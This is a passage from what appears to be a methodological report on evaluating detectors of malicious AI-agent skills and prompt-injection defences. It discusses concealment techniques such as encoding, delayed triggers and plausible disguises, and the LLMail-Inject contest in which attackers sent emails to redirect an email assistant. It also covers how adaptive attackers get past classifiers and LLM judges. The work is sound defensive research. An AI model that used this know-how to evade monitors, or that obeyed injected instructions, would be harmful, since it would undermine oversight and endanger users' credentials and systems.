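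The level can even rise while a skill becomes easier to catch. Adding three more kinds of harmful function to recipe-scaler in plain sight would move it up to Level 3, but each new function gives a static scanner another chance to match a rule. If each visible function had an independent 30% chance of triggering an alert, a scanner would flag a skill with one such function 30% of the time and a skill with five 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

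### Separate scores for harm and concealment

Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring harm and concealment separately. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026), which presents a multi-stage detector, labels each of 390 skills, 55 of them malicious, with its attack types and a stealth rating. The rating runs from 1 (plain-text malicious commands) to 5 (advanced obfuscation with conditional triggers, which delay an action until some condition is met). The separation is incomplete because obfuscation is also one of the seven attack types.

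Hou and Yang's results also cast doubt on the order of the scale. They hid credential theft with five different techniques and recorded the suspicion score, from 0 to 1, that the detector's static stage gave each one. Encoding scored 0.35, barely above the 0.3 threshold for sending a skill on for further analysis. Conditional triggers, which belong at the top of the stealth scale, scored 0.70. The complete detector caught all 100 test variants, so its recall can't rank the techniques either.

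*SkillsMetric* grades its malicious samples as easy, medium or hard and balances the grades across attack types. This balance is useful because comparing hard samples with easy ones does not then also compare different attacks. Harder samples have deeper obfuscation and more plausible disguises. It is better to score these two properties separately, because deep obfuscation keeps a detector from reading the content, while a plausible disguise makes it misclassify what it reads.

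An evaluator could start from criteria like these:

| Score | Harm if the skill works | Work needed to read the harmful step | Fit with the advertised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm to the person who installs it | Readable as stored | Unrelated to the task |
| 1 | Damage or exposure limited to the files used in the task | One conversion, such as decoding a string or joining two parts | Related to the task but unnecessary |
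| 2 | Exposed credentials, outside control of the computer, or damage to other files | Several conversions, or readable only when the skill runs | Looks like a normal step in the task |

Plant-waterer scores 2 for harm and 0 in both concealment columns. Recipe-scaler scores 1 for harm, 2 for the work needed to read it and 1 for its fit with the task. The evaluator shouldn't add the scores, because that would recreate the single level.

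Written criteria also have to settle cases that raters would otherwise decide differently:

- **Several harmful steps.** Raters should score concealment on the least hidden one, because a detector needs to find only one to flag the skill. If recipe-scaler gains three undisguised functions, its score for hidden content drops to 0.
- **Whose harm counts.** Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, confirmed 131 malicious skills in three marketplaces, or 211 if they included offensive tools. They kept such tools separate unless the tool attacked its own user or agent.
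- **What counts as documentation.** If it includes the whole of SKILL.md, a hostile instruction written there in plain words is documented. If it means only the short description that users see, the same instruction is a shadow feature.

Shadow features are still worth recording, but in a column of their own, because an undisclosed function need not be disguised.

### Agreement between raters

Two people should score every sample without discussing it or seeing any detector's results. If they often disagree, the criteria are too vague for others to apply. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples on which they agree, but two raters who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance.

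Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, given how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters label 100 skills as hidden or plain. Both choose "hidden" for 20 skills and "plain" for 65, so they agree on 85%. The first rater chose "hidden" 25 times in all and the second 30 times. The agreement expected by chance is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.63.

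Now suppose both raters choose "plain" for 85 skills, the first chooses "hidden" for eight others, and the second chooses "hidden" for the remaining seven. They again agree on 85%, but never that a skill is "hidden". Chance agreement is 86%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

For ordered scores, evaluators can use weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 0 and 2 more heavily than one between 0 and 1. A separate kappa for each column makes sense because raters will probably agree more often on the number of conversions than on what looks like a normal step. Evaluators should calculate kappa from the scores raters gave before discussing their differences.

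Liu and colleagues report high kappas of 0.91 for assigning vulnerabilities to patterns and 0.83 for identifying shadow features. They report no kappa for the levels, which follow from those labels by rule, but a single disagreement about a shadow feature can move a skill from Level 1 to Level 2. The two raters had defined the patterns, so their agreement shows that the scheme's designers could apply it consistently. A better test would have an outsider work from the written criteria alone.

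Their agreement on whether a skill was malicious is also difficult to interpret. They report 94.5% agreement, a kappa of 0.89 and nine disagreements, which they resolved by joint review. Nine disagreements would be 5.5% of about 164 skills, but the two researchers reviewed 762. The percentage may cover only some of the 762 skills, or the nine may be only some of the disagreements. Anyone who publishes a kappa should state how many samples were used to calculate it and preferably include the full table of both raters' labels.

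Guo and colleagues had two reviewers check the labels on 300 of their generated skills, and the reviewers agreed on every one. This supports the accuracy of the labels, but checking an existing label is easier than choosing one from scratch, and seeing the label may sway both reviewers in the same direction. Kappa is undefined if both reviewers answer "correct" every time, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

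### Checking the scores against an outcome

Raters can agree perfectly on a sophistication score even if it measures nothing useful. To check whether the score is useful, an evaluator needs to compare it with an outcome that wasn't used to define it.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) found that researchers understood very little about how to quantify obfuscation. For packed malware, which is stored in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks itself when it runs, the survey proposed measuring obfuscation by the effort needed to unpack a sample. For agent skills, the equivalent would be the time analysts take to find the harmful step with a fixed set of tools, without knowing the samples' scores. If samples that score 2 for hidden content take no longer than samples that score 0, the criteria need revising.

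The comparison should be between samples with the same harm score. Otherwise analysts might take less time over the more harmful skills because they contain more to find.

Detector recall is quick to obtain, but it is usually the result that the evaluator wants to explain, so it is a poor check on concealment scores. If an evaluator adjusts the scoring criteria until higher scores go with lower recall, a later finding that recall falls as concealment rises only reflects that adjustment. A sound score may go with higher recall on one detector and lower recall on another, because encoding can expose a sample to some static scanners. Evaluators can validate the score against analyst time first, then test how it relates to recall.

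Liu and colleagues point out that the registries removed all 157 skills they reported. This independent outcome supports their judgement that the skills were malicious, but it can't show whether the better hidden skills were harder to notice, because the researchers had given the registries evidence about each one.

### Categories without an order

Categories are ordered only if each one has more of some property than the one before. Samples can therefore be ordered by the number of conversions needed to read a harmful step, but not by Guo and colleagues' insertion strategies.

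Guo and colleagues' three strategies for prompt injection can be ordered in several ways. The steganographic strategy hides the instruction best from a human reader, partial injection changes the least text, and full camouflage worked most often when they generated samples. Recall gives another order. The static mode of Sentry's scanner caught 5.1% of the partial injections and 8.5% of the skills with full camouflage, so a few inserted sentences were slightly harder for it to catch than a whole document with a false purpose. The four code strategies differ even less in how reliably they work, with between 92.6% and 96.6% of the generated candidates passing verification. They also have no natural scale that would rank a new script file above or below a function added to an existing script.

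If such strategies were numbered 1, 2 and 3, the average of those numbers would be meaningless, so the evaluator should report recall for each strategy separately. With ordered scores, the evaluator can also test whether recall falls from each score to the next, or use a rank correlation, which relies only on the order. Averaging the scores also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, which the criteria in the table above don't justify.

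### Levels defined by what scanners miss

If samples are labeled sophisticated because current scanners miss them, then the statement that scanners miss sophisticated samples is true by definition. The scanners used to select the samples will have a recall of zero on them, and any new scanner that catches a few of them will look like an improvement even if it misses many samples that the old ones caught.

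The level would also depend on the choice of scanner. Guo and colleagues' 703 skills from real circulation include 609 that deliver malware and 33 that steal credentials:

| Detector | Malware delivery missed (of 609) | Credential theft missed (of 33) |
|---|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 4 | 30 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 165 | 13 |

These counts follow from the recall that Guo and colleagues report. Based on VirusTotal's results, nearly all the skills that steal credentials would be labeled sophisticated, but almost none of those that deliver malware would. Based on AI-Infra-Guard's results, the label would apply to 165 of the skills that deliver malware and fewer than half of those that steal credentials.

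A level of this kind also goes out of date, because the same file drops to a lower level once a vendor adds a rule. A comparison between two years would therefore mix changes in attacks with changes in scanners. Porcella and colleagues' definition of novelty has a similar weakness, because it includes being unrecognisable to pattern-matching antivirus software, and a sample can lose that property quickly.

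Etteib and colleagues take a better approach with their category of hidden malicious skills, which pose as benign while carrying dangerous commands or code. They placed 82 of their 131 confirmed skills in it and then found that the scanners they compared missed most of the 82. Because they assigned skills to the category by their disguise, the scanners could have caught every one, so the misses are evidence of how well the scanners work. A test set can still include what each scanner missed, as long as the misses are recorded in a separate column with the scanner's name, version and scan date.

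## Measuring effort in attempts, time and cost

A sophistication score is based on the finished sample, so it can't show how many earlier versions the attacker discarded. To measure that effort, an evaluator can have people or programs try to get past a detector, then record how many attempts and how much time and money they used before they succeeded. The result depends on who is trying, what they know about the detector and what feedback they get, so the evaluator has to record those as well.

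### The LLMail-Inject challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that produced a large public record of such attempts. The organisers simulated an email assistant built on a language model, and each participant played an attacker who could send the user one email. An attack succeeded if no defence detected it and the assistant, after reading the email, sent a message that the user had not asked for, with the right recipient and content.

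On the first two of the four levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. On the third, the user asked about a topic, and the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. The fourth worked the same way, but the attacker also had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email.

The organisers used five defences:

- Spotlighting, which marks the email text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.
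- Prompt Shield, a text classifier from Microsoft.
- TaskTracker, which checks whether the model's internal activations shift away from the user's task after it reads the emails.
- An "LLM judge", which is a language-model classifier.
- All of these together.

Each sub-level combined a level, a defence and one of two assistant models. A second phase used stronger defences and only the first two levels.

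| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dates | 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 | 13 March to 17 April 2025 |
| New teams | 292 | 110 |
| New participants | 621 | 218 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Sub-levels | 40 | 24 |

Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked in general, but not the assistant's system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. They never saw the assistant's replies. After each submission, they received five yes-or-no results: whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the email had passed the defence, whether the assistant had called the email tool, whether the recipient was correct, and whether the content was correct. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and participants could win cash prizes for solving sub-levels early, with more for the harder ones.

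### Success per submission and per team

Fewer than 1% of the submissions in Phase 1 succeeded, about 3,000 of 371,000. A team could try as often as it liked and needed only one success, so this low rate doesn't show that the defences were strong. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a sub-level that eventually solved it. The second column of the table gives this rate for the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third column covers all levels of Phase 1, and the last comes from a separate check on 1,000 real workplace emails.

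| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All together | 16.6% | Not reported | 10.0% |

The text classifier and the LLM judge differ by a factor of about two in team success and almost six in attempts. Both figures are useful because a defence that most attackers eventually get past may still slow them down considerably. The false positive rate should be reported with them, since a detector that flagged every email would also be impossible to get past.

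The team success rate gives a team that tried a sub-level only once the same weight as one that made a thousand submissions, and teams chose where to spend their time. This could skew comparisons between defences, but the defences ranked similarly when the researchers looked only at teams that had solved several sub-levels, so uneven effort probably didn't determine the order.

The contest also shows why evading the detector should not by itself count as a success. In Phase 1, about 180,000 submissions went undetected, but the assistant called the email tool for only 7,200 of them (4%), compared with 19% of the submissions that a defence detected. Some of the undetected emails may have been harmless probes, and the changes that hid others from the detector may also have made them ineffective. An evaluator who counted every undetected email as a successful attack would have reported about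 60 times the actual number.

Phase 2 can't show how much any single improvement added to the attackers' effort, because the organisers changed the classifier, the judge's prompt and the system instructions at the same time and also blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No team got past the combined defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant.

### Attack potential

Security certification has estimated effort for longer. *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, scores an attack on five factors. The total is the attack potential, which represents the minimum an attacker needs for the attack to succeed.

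| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
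| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke types |

A total of 0 to 9 is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. Suppose a proficient person with an ordinary computer and unlimited submissions needs three weeks to get a malicious skill past a public scanner. That attack scores 3 for expertise and 4 for time, and the total of 7 counts as basic. If it also required restricted information about the scanner's rules, it would score 10 and count as enhanced-basic.

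The manual warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. Nobody appears to have calibrated them for malicious-content detectors, so the five separate entries are more useful than the total. The factors can also substitute for one another. An expert may need only a day for work that takes a beginner a month, and a freely shared tool can remove the need for expertise.

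An evaluator who knows how fast the detector returns verdicts can convert attempts into time. In the manual's example, an attacker has to guess a pass number. There are 5,026 possible numbers, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so this takes about 42 hours.

By the same calculation, the time scores for the LLMail-Inject averages of 89 and 506 attempts depend on how often the attacker gets a verdict. If a marketplace returned one every minute, 89 attempts would take an hour and a half and 506 would take eight and a half hours, so both would score 0. With one verdict a day, 89 attempts would take about three months and score 10, while 506 would take over 16 months and score 19. Limiting submissions can therefore make an attack take longer without any change to the detector, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

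### Performance against attack strength

A detector that withstands ten attempts may fail at a hundred, so a single figure doesn't fully describe its performance. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, propose testing a classifier against a simulated attacker. The evaluator first specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge covers the training data, the features the classifier uses, its type and parameters, and any feedback from it. The evaluator then increases the capability step by step, measures performance each time and plots the results. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, calls this plot a security evaluation curve.

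In one example, Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated attacker knew each filter's parameters and could add or disguise up to a set number of words in every spam email. They summarized each filter's performance by how much spam it caught at false positive rates of up to 10%.

The eight filters performed almost equally when the attacker changed no words, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates, and all had dropped to zero by the time the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words. One filter did better than the other seven throughout.

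These curves could not rise, because the horizontal axis was a limit on what the attacker could do. An attacker who may change 20 words can still change only ten if that works better. A curve that plots recall against the amount of obfuscation in the sample can rise, because encoding can make a script easier to detect. An evaluator who expects a steady fall could mistake a rise for an error in the test.

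For human testers, the natural limits are on attempts, hours or money. The evaluator can plot the share of testers who have not got past the detector after 10, 50 or 200 attempts.

### What to record

The evaluator needs to define the unit of effort before the test begins. An attempt can be any submission that returns a verdict, including harmless probes that testers send to learn how the detector behaves. If several testers share what they learn, effort should be measured for the team rather than for each tester, because their results are not independent.

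| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Every submission in order, with its verdict, up to and including the first success |
| Time | Hours of work, and separately the days from first to last submission |
| Model use | Name and version of any language model that helped, number of calls and total price |
| Feedback | Verdict only, verdict with reasons, or a numerical score |
| Knowledge | Public documentation, source code, or a private copy of the detector |
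| Tester | Relevant experience, and earlier work against this or a similar detector |
| Ending | Success, limit reached, or gave up, with the reason |

Feedback matters because testers who see a score can tell whether a failed draft came closer to succeeding than the last one, which they can't learn from a pass-or-fail verdict alone. The five results in LLMail-Inject provided an intermediate level of feedback by showing the stage at which an attack had failed. Reports should group results separately when testers received different feedback.

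A private copy of the detector matters even more, because attackers who run it on their own computers can make thousands of attempts that its operator never sees, then upload only the version that passed. A marketplace's log of rejected uploads would then record almost none of the attackers' effort.

The number of attempts also doesn't always rise with the hours spent. One tester may think for a day and submit twice, while another sends 500 small variations in an hour. Recording both hours and attempts lets readers judge which would matter to the attackers they are worried about. The time and money the defender spends on each analysis don't belong in these columns.

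### Testers who never succeed

The averages of 89, 159 and 506 attempts cover only teams that eventually succeeded, and 68% of teams never succeeded at the LLM-judge sub-level in the table above. Leaving out the unsuccessful teams makes a detector look easier to beat than it is, probably more so for strong detectors, because more teams fail against them. The true gap between the judge and the text classifier may therefore be wider than the gap between their averages.

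If a tester stops after 200 attempts without success, the number of attempts that tester would have needed is unknown but greater than 200. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Excluding the tester's result wastes that information, and recording it as a success at attempt 200 is wrong.

The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. At each success, it takes the number of testers still trying, *n*, and the number who succeed at that point, *d*. It then multiplies the share of testers still blocked by

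1 − *d*/*n*

Testers who stop early count in *n* up to the point where they stop.

Suppose ten testers each have up to 200 attempts to get a skill with a fixed, harmless test behaviour past a detector. Five succeed, two give up, and three reach the limit.

| Attempt | Event | Still trying just before | Estimated share still blocked |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 8 | One succeeds | 10 | 90.0% |
| 15 | One succeeds | 9 | 80.0% |
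| 30 | One succeeds | 8 | 70.0% |
| 40 | One gives up | 7 | 70.0% |
| 60 | One succeeds | 6 | 58.3% |
| 90 | One gives up | 5 | 58.3% |
| 120 | One succeeds | 4 | 43.8% |
| 200 | Three reach the limit | 3 | 43.8% |

At attempt 60, for example, one of the six testers still trying succeeded, so the share fell from 70% to 70% × 5/6 = 58.3%.

The five successful testers needed 47 attempts on average, with a median of 30. For all ten testers, the estimated median is 120, the smallest number of attempts after which no more than half are still blocked. The average for all ten can't be calculated because nobody knows how many attempts the last three would have needed.

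The method assumes that the two testers who gave up would have done about as well as those who kept going, which is doubtful if they quit because they had run out of ideas. The evaluator can check how much this assumption matters by calculating the result at both extremes. The share of testers still blocked after 200 attempts would be 50% if neither of the two would ever have succeeded, and 30% if both had been about to succeed. Asking testers why they stopped can help narrow this range.

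Ten testers is also a very small sample. The standard error of the 43.8% is about 17 percentage points, so a comparison between two detectors using samples this small would detect only a large difference.

The LLMail-Inject data contain a team identifier and a time for every submission, so anyone could repeat this analysis with the unsuccessful teams included. They could also report a median or the full curve, which would describe the typical team better than the average does. For the LLM judge, the average count was 506 and the standard deviation was 948, which suggests that a few very persistent teams pulled the average up.

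### Skill, reuse and automation

Measured effort depends on who took part. A contest with prizes attracts volunteers who enjoy the problem, while a company's own testers may know the detector too well or have only a week to spare. If ten beginners fail, that is little evidence of how an expert would do. An evaluator can report results by experience level, but may be unable to hire the best attackers at any price.

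Counting attempts to first success also leaves out the effort of reusing an attack, which may take minutes even if the method took weeks to find. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the work of identifying an attack separately from the work of exploiting it, and gives a script published on the internet as an example. According to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body for secure devices, more than four months of work scores 6 points in the smartcard scheme for finding the attack and 10 for exploiting it. The scheme then adds the two scores.

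For detectors, it is better not to add the attempts needed to find a disguise to those needed to reuse it. If an attacker makes 500 attempts to find a disguise and then uses it in 314 skills, the number VirusTotal traced to one ClawHub account, the search averages about 1.6 attempts per skill. After a first success, the evaluator can ask the tester to get several different skills past the same detector and report those attempts separately.

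Attackers can also reuse attacks on systems they never tested. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not been part of it, without adapting them. Of these attacks, 58% worked on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 set to high reasoning.

Automation makes the attempts themselves cheap. At an assumed two cents to write and submit each draft, 506 attempts would cost about ten dollars. The researchers also had a language model write 500 new attacks from a summary of the successful ones, without feedback or revision. Ninety of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that automated attackers could still succeed against models that had resisted nearly all attacks from a human contest, and that more capable attackers did better. An attempt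 count from human testers can therefore overstate the cost to an attacker with a good model, and any price in the report should include a date.

### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Most detector tests involve no attackers. The evaluator collects samples once and runs every detector on them. Biggio and colleagues point out that ordinary performance tests assume a classifier will face the same sort of data in use as in the test. An attacker who reacts to the classifier breaks that assumption.

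A detector's performance on a fixed test set is only an upper bound on its performance against attackers who adapt. These attackers can start with the samples in the set, keep any that pass, and change the others until one gets through. They therefore evade detection at least as often as the fixed samples do, and usually more often.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be very wide. When the LLMail-Inject researchers reran the LLM judge on the 25,323 Phase 1 attacks that had triggered the email tool, many of them written for other defences, it caught 99.4%. But when teams attacked the judge itself, nearly a third of those that tried the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports an even larger gap for two other defences, where attack success rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.

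The upper bound applies only to attackers who adapt. Many don't, and a detector may do better against them than on a test set full of elaborately obfuscated samples. Tests on a fixed set are also easier to repeat, and they allow a fair comparison of two detectors on identical samples.

A test with adaptive attackers gives a tighter bound, but it is still an upper bound. If ten testers each fail in 200 attempts, an eleventh might succeed, or one of the ten might have succeeded on attempt 201. The report should state the test's limits along with the result, for example "no success by ten testers in 200 attempts each, when testers saw verdicts but not scores".

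## Collecting malicious and benign samples

Every recall figure depends on how the evaluator found the malicious samples. Most searches use some kind of detector, and any sample the detector misses never enters the test set. The best-hidden samples, which matter most for testing obfuscation, are therefore the most likely to be missing.

### How 98,380 skills became 157

Liu and colleagues collected skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills on GitHub. They narrowed the collection in three steps, each of which can exclude skills whose malicious content is well hidden.

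| Step | Skills left | Well-hidden skills it can lose |
|---|---:|---|
| Collection from two registries | 98,380 | Attacks sent directly to a victim or kept in private repositories |
| Search for 14 static patterns | 4,287 | Disguises that match no known pattern |
| Runs of up to 60 seconds in a container | 762 | Attacks that wait for a condition or check for a test environment |
| Review by two people | 157 | Harmful steps that pass for a normal function |

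The researchers based the static patterns on documented incidents and a pilot study of 200 random skills. The patterns included encoded commands, but this step could still miss less familiar kinds of obfuscation. They classed the 94,093 skills that matched nothing as likely benign. Their closest check of this group came when they drew 150 skills from it to use as benign examples in a test. They read and ran each one, and replaced 12 on which they disagreed. Even 150 clean skills in a row would be consistent with up to about 2% of the group, or nearly 1,900 skills, being malicious.

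Next, they ran each candidate in a container with fake access keys and recorded its network, file and system activity. They kept a skill for the next stage if it sent out a fake key, made an undocumented connection, decoded and ran hidden code, or unexpectedly raised its privileges. This test can miss a skill that only slants the agent's answers, since it need not do any of these things. The containers sensibly blocked outgoing traffic after recording it, but this also meant that skills could not download the second stage of an attack from an outside server.

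The reviewers confirmed a skill only if both rated it at least "probably" malicious. Most of the 605 skills they rejected were benign tools with security functions, such as penetration-testing utilities and credential managers. A malicious skill that imitated a credential manager well enough would also have been among the 605.

### Triggers that never fired

Liu and colleagues reviewed a random tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, to estimate what they had missed. Of these 413 skills, they judged that 93.2% (385) contained dormant triggers, such as a date or a production server's hostname, that had not fired within the 60-second window. Another 4.9% (20) were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% (8) were attacks that store something in one session and use it in a later one.

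Scaling that up to all 4,130 would add about 3,930 malicious skills to the 157, raising the malicious share of the registries from 0.16% to about 4.2%, a 26-fold increase.

The higher figure is open to doubt. The reviewers judged the dormant skills by reading them, since no trigger fired. If they were right, about 95% of the skills flagged by the static patterns were malicious, which is hard to reconcile with the study's argument that static analysis can't separate malice from ordinary configuration. The counts also conflict. The 605 skills rejected at the last step belong to the 4,130, so about 60 of them should be in the sample of 413. Most of the 605 were benign, which suggests the sample has more than 30 benign skills, but the reviewers counted only 20. They also had no category for an ordinary skill that reads an access key for a good reason. Some of the 385 may well contain harmless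 conditional code.

The search can't show how common advanced concealment is. Liu and colleagues put ten of the 157 skills that were identified as malicious within a minute (6.4%) at their advanced level, but nobody assigned levels to the other 3,930. If those are all malicious, the advanced share could be from 0.2%, if none of them is advanced, to 96%, if all are.

Evaluators who run a similar search can measure what it misses by adding harmless test skills with known types of concealment at the start and counting how many remain after each step. If nine in ten plain skills reach the final review but only two in ten with delayed triggers do, the collection under-represents delayed triggers by a factor of four or five relative to plain skills.

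### The wild samples in MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues used a different method to collect their 703 wild samples, which are skills found in real circulation. They started with skills that security blogs, vendors and incident lists had already reported, then searched ClawHub and its mirrors for those skills, for others by the same accounts, and for skills with related tags and topics.

Registries often delete malicious skills soon after they are reported, so many were already gone. For these, the researchers reconstructed every past revision from the version history of the repository that had hosted the skill. They compared each revision with the original report, by commit hash, code snippet or described behaviour, to avoid collecting a version that the skill's author had cleaned up. Two researchers read every skill before it entered the collection.

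This method recovers samples that a search of the live registry would miss, but it starts from attacks that somebody has already caught. Adding other skills by the same accounts also enlarges the biggest campaigns. The resulting samples lack variety. 86.3% of the samples use the fake-prerequisite method described earlier, and two of the 50 accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81%). One cryptocurrency-theft campaign accounts for 247 skills, over a third.

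Detectors rank very differently on MalSkillBench's wild samples than on the full benchmark, which also includes generated samples. The wild samples are useful for measuring how a detector handles reported campaigns, but they contain too few kinds of concealment to measure much else.

### Near-identical samples and campaigns

Of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills, 85 are based on a template and share 26 identical lines. A detector that recognises those lines will catch all 85, and one that doesn't may miss them all. If a detector catches half of the other 72 skills, its recall is 77.1% if it catches all 85 and 22.9% if it misses them all. The usual 95% margin of error, which assumes that the 157 samples are independent, would be about 7 percentage points either way and would greatly understate the uncertainty.

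The effective sample size makes the problem visible. If *m* is the number of skills in each group of near-identical samples, and a detector always treats a whole group alike, then

effective sample size = (Σ*m*)² / Σ*m*²

If the other 72 skills are all independent, the effective sample size is 157² / (85² + 72) = 3.4, so recall on the 157 skills would be about as uncertain as recall on three or four unrelated ones. Counting the template once gives 73 groups, and the detector's recall is then 50.7% if it detects the template and 49.3% if it doesn't.

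Recall per skill estimates the share of malicious uploads that a marketplace would catch if the same campaigns continued. Recall per campaign is better for comparing disguises, because a publisher who uploads the same disguise 85 times tests the detector against only one disguise.

Removing exact copies can leave many near-duplicates in a dataset. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public sources, including the similarly named MalSkillBench, and began with 8,414 malicious records. Removing identical texts left 7,562, and ignoring differences in line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines left 7,539. Grouping similar texts produced only 4,588 families. MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills contained only 3,430 distinct texts.

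These families don't necessarily correspond to campaigns, since unrelated authors may copy the same template and one attacker may write several templates. An account name isn't enough to identify a campaign either. Liu and colleagues found that three publishers had released a family of skills that used the same software packages and infrastructure. Evaluators can therefore group skills by account, shared text, server addresses and release times, and record which of these they used to place each skill in its group.

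Removing duplicates can also discard the obfuscated samples under study. If the comparison ignores invisible characters, it treats a plain skill and its disguised version as the same sample. It is safer to remove duplicates before making any obfuscated variants, and then keep each variant in the same group as its original. The comparison should also cover every file, because two skills with identical instructions may have different scripts.

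### Splits by date and source

Researchers need to test a detector on samples they didn't use to train it or to adjust its rules or prompt. A random split often puts one sample from a campaign in the training set and a near-duplicate in the test set. Putting all of a campaign's samples in the same set prevents this.

A split by date also imitates real use, in which a detector built on past attacks has to detect new ones. The relevant date is when the skill first appeared, not when the researcher collected it. Version history can supply this date, but authors can falsify commit dates, so a registry's own upload record is better evidence. If a campaign continues past the cutoff, all its samples belong with the older ones.

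Sample dates also matter when testing commercial scanners, even if the evaluator doesn't train a model. Guo and colleagues found their wild samples through public reports and tested the latest version of every scanner, so vendors could have already written rules from the same reports. Comparing recall on skills published before and after a scanner's last update would show whether such rules improved detection.

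Wang and colleagues compared random splits with splits by family and by source, but did not split by date. The choice of split mattered most for benign skills. A simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged 9.4% of benign skills under a random split and 62.4% when the test skills came from sources absent from its training data. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from those new sources. Apparently, it had learned the style of the benign skills in its training sources and treated unfamiliar styles as malicious. Splitting by family made much less difference to its overall score.

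### Where benign labels come from

Guo and colleagues used the 4,000 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub as their benign set. They reasoned that false alarms on popular skills affect the most users and that attackers often imitate these skills. They treated the skills as reliably benign because they were popular and had passed the marketplace's screening, but they don't report reviewing the skills by hand.

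Popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* reports 247,000 installations of 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills in one campaign. The marketplace's screening is also less certain than a "benign" label suggests. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the marketplace's verdicts on 67,453 skills and the results of three scanners that feed into them. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and all three agreed on just 0.69% of the whole collection. A language model produced the final verdicts, and Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, warn that these are not human-checked ground truth.

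If the screening misses a malicious skill, the skill is labeled benign. A detector that flags it is then scored as making a false positive, while a detector that misses it is scored as correct. Suppose 40 of 4,000 samples labeled benign are really malicious. A detector that catches all 40 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would appear to have a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

The screening can also favour a particular detector. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal's Code Insight labels malicious, so those skills were unlikely to enter the benign set. This may partly explain VirusTotal's very low false positive rate.

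Wang and colleagues were stricter, accepting only 2,251 of 48,217 benign candidates for their main set. They left out skills whose only evidence of being benign was that a marketplace or scanner had not flagged them, including all 4,000 from MalSkillBench. They also excluded 34 texts that some sources had labeled malicious and others benign.

Reviewers with limited time can check a random sample of the benign set, plus every skill that a detector flags. Checking only the flagged skills would correct false positives but miss any malicious skills that no detector flagged.

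### Benign skills that look suspicious

Legitimate security tools belong in the benign set because they do many of the same things as malicious skills. The tools that Liu and colleagues' reviewers rejected would have been good candidates. Instead, the researchers drew their 150 benign test skills from those that had matched no static pattern. This removed most of the difficult cases, so the 99.6% precision they report is weak evidence of how their method would treat a credential manager. The figure is also inconsistent with their error count. They averaged 0.6 false positives per round over five rounds, or three in total. With at most 150 correct detections, precision can't exceed 98.0%.

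A test of obfuscation also needs benign skills that contain encoded or unusual content for ordinary reasons. Developers embed images as encoded text, compress scripts to save space and put fake keys in test files. Comments are common in document templates, and some languages need invisible joining characters to display words correctly.

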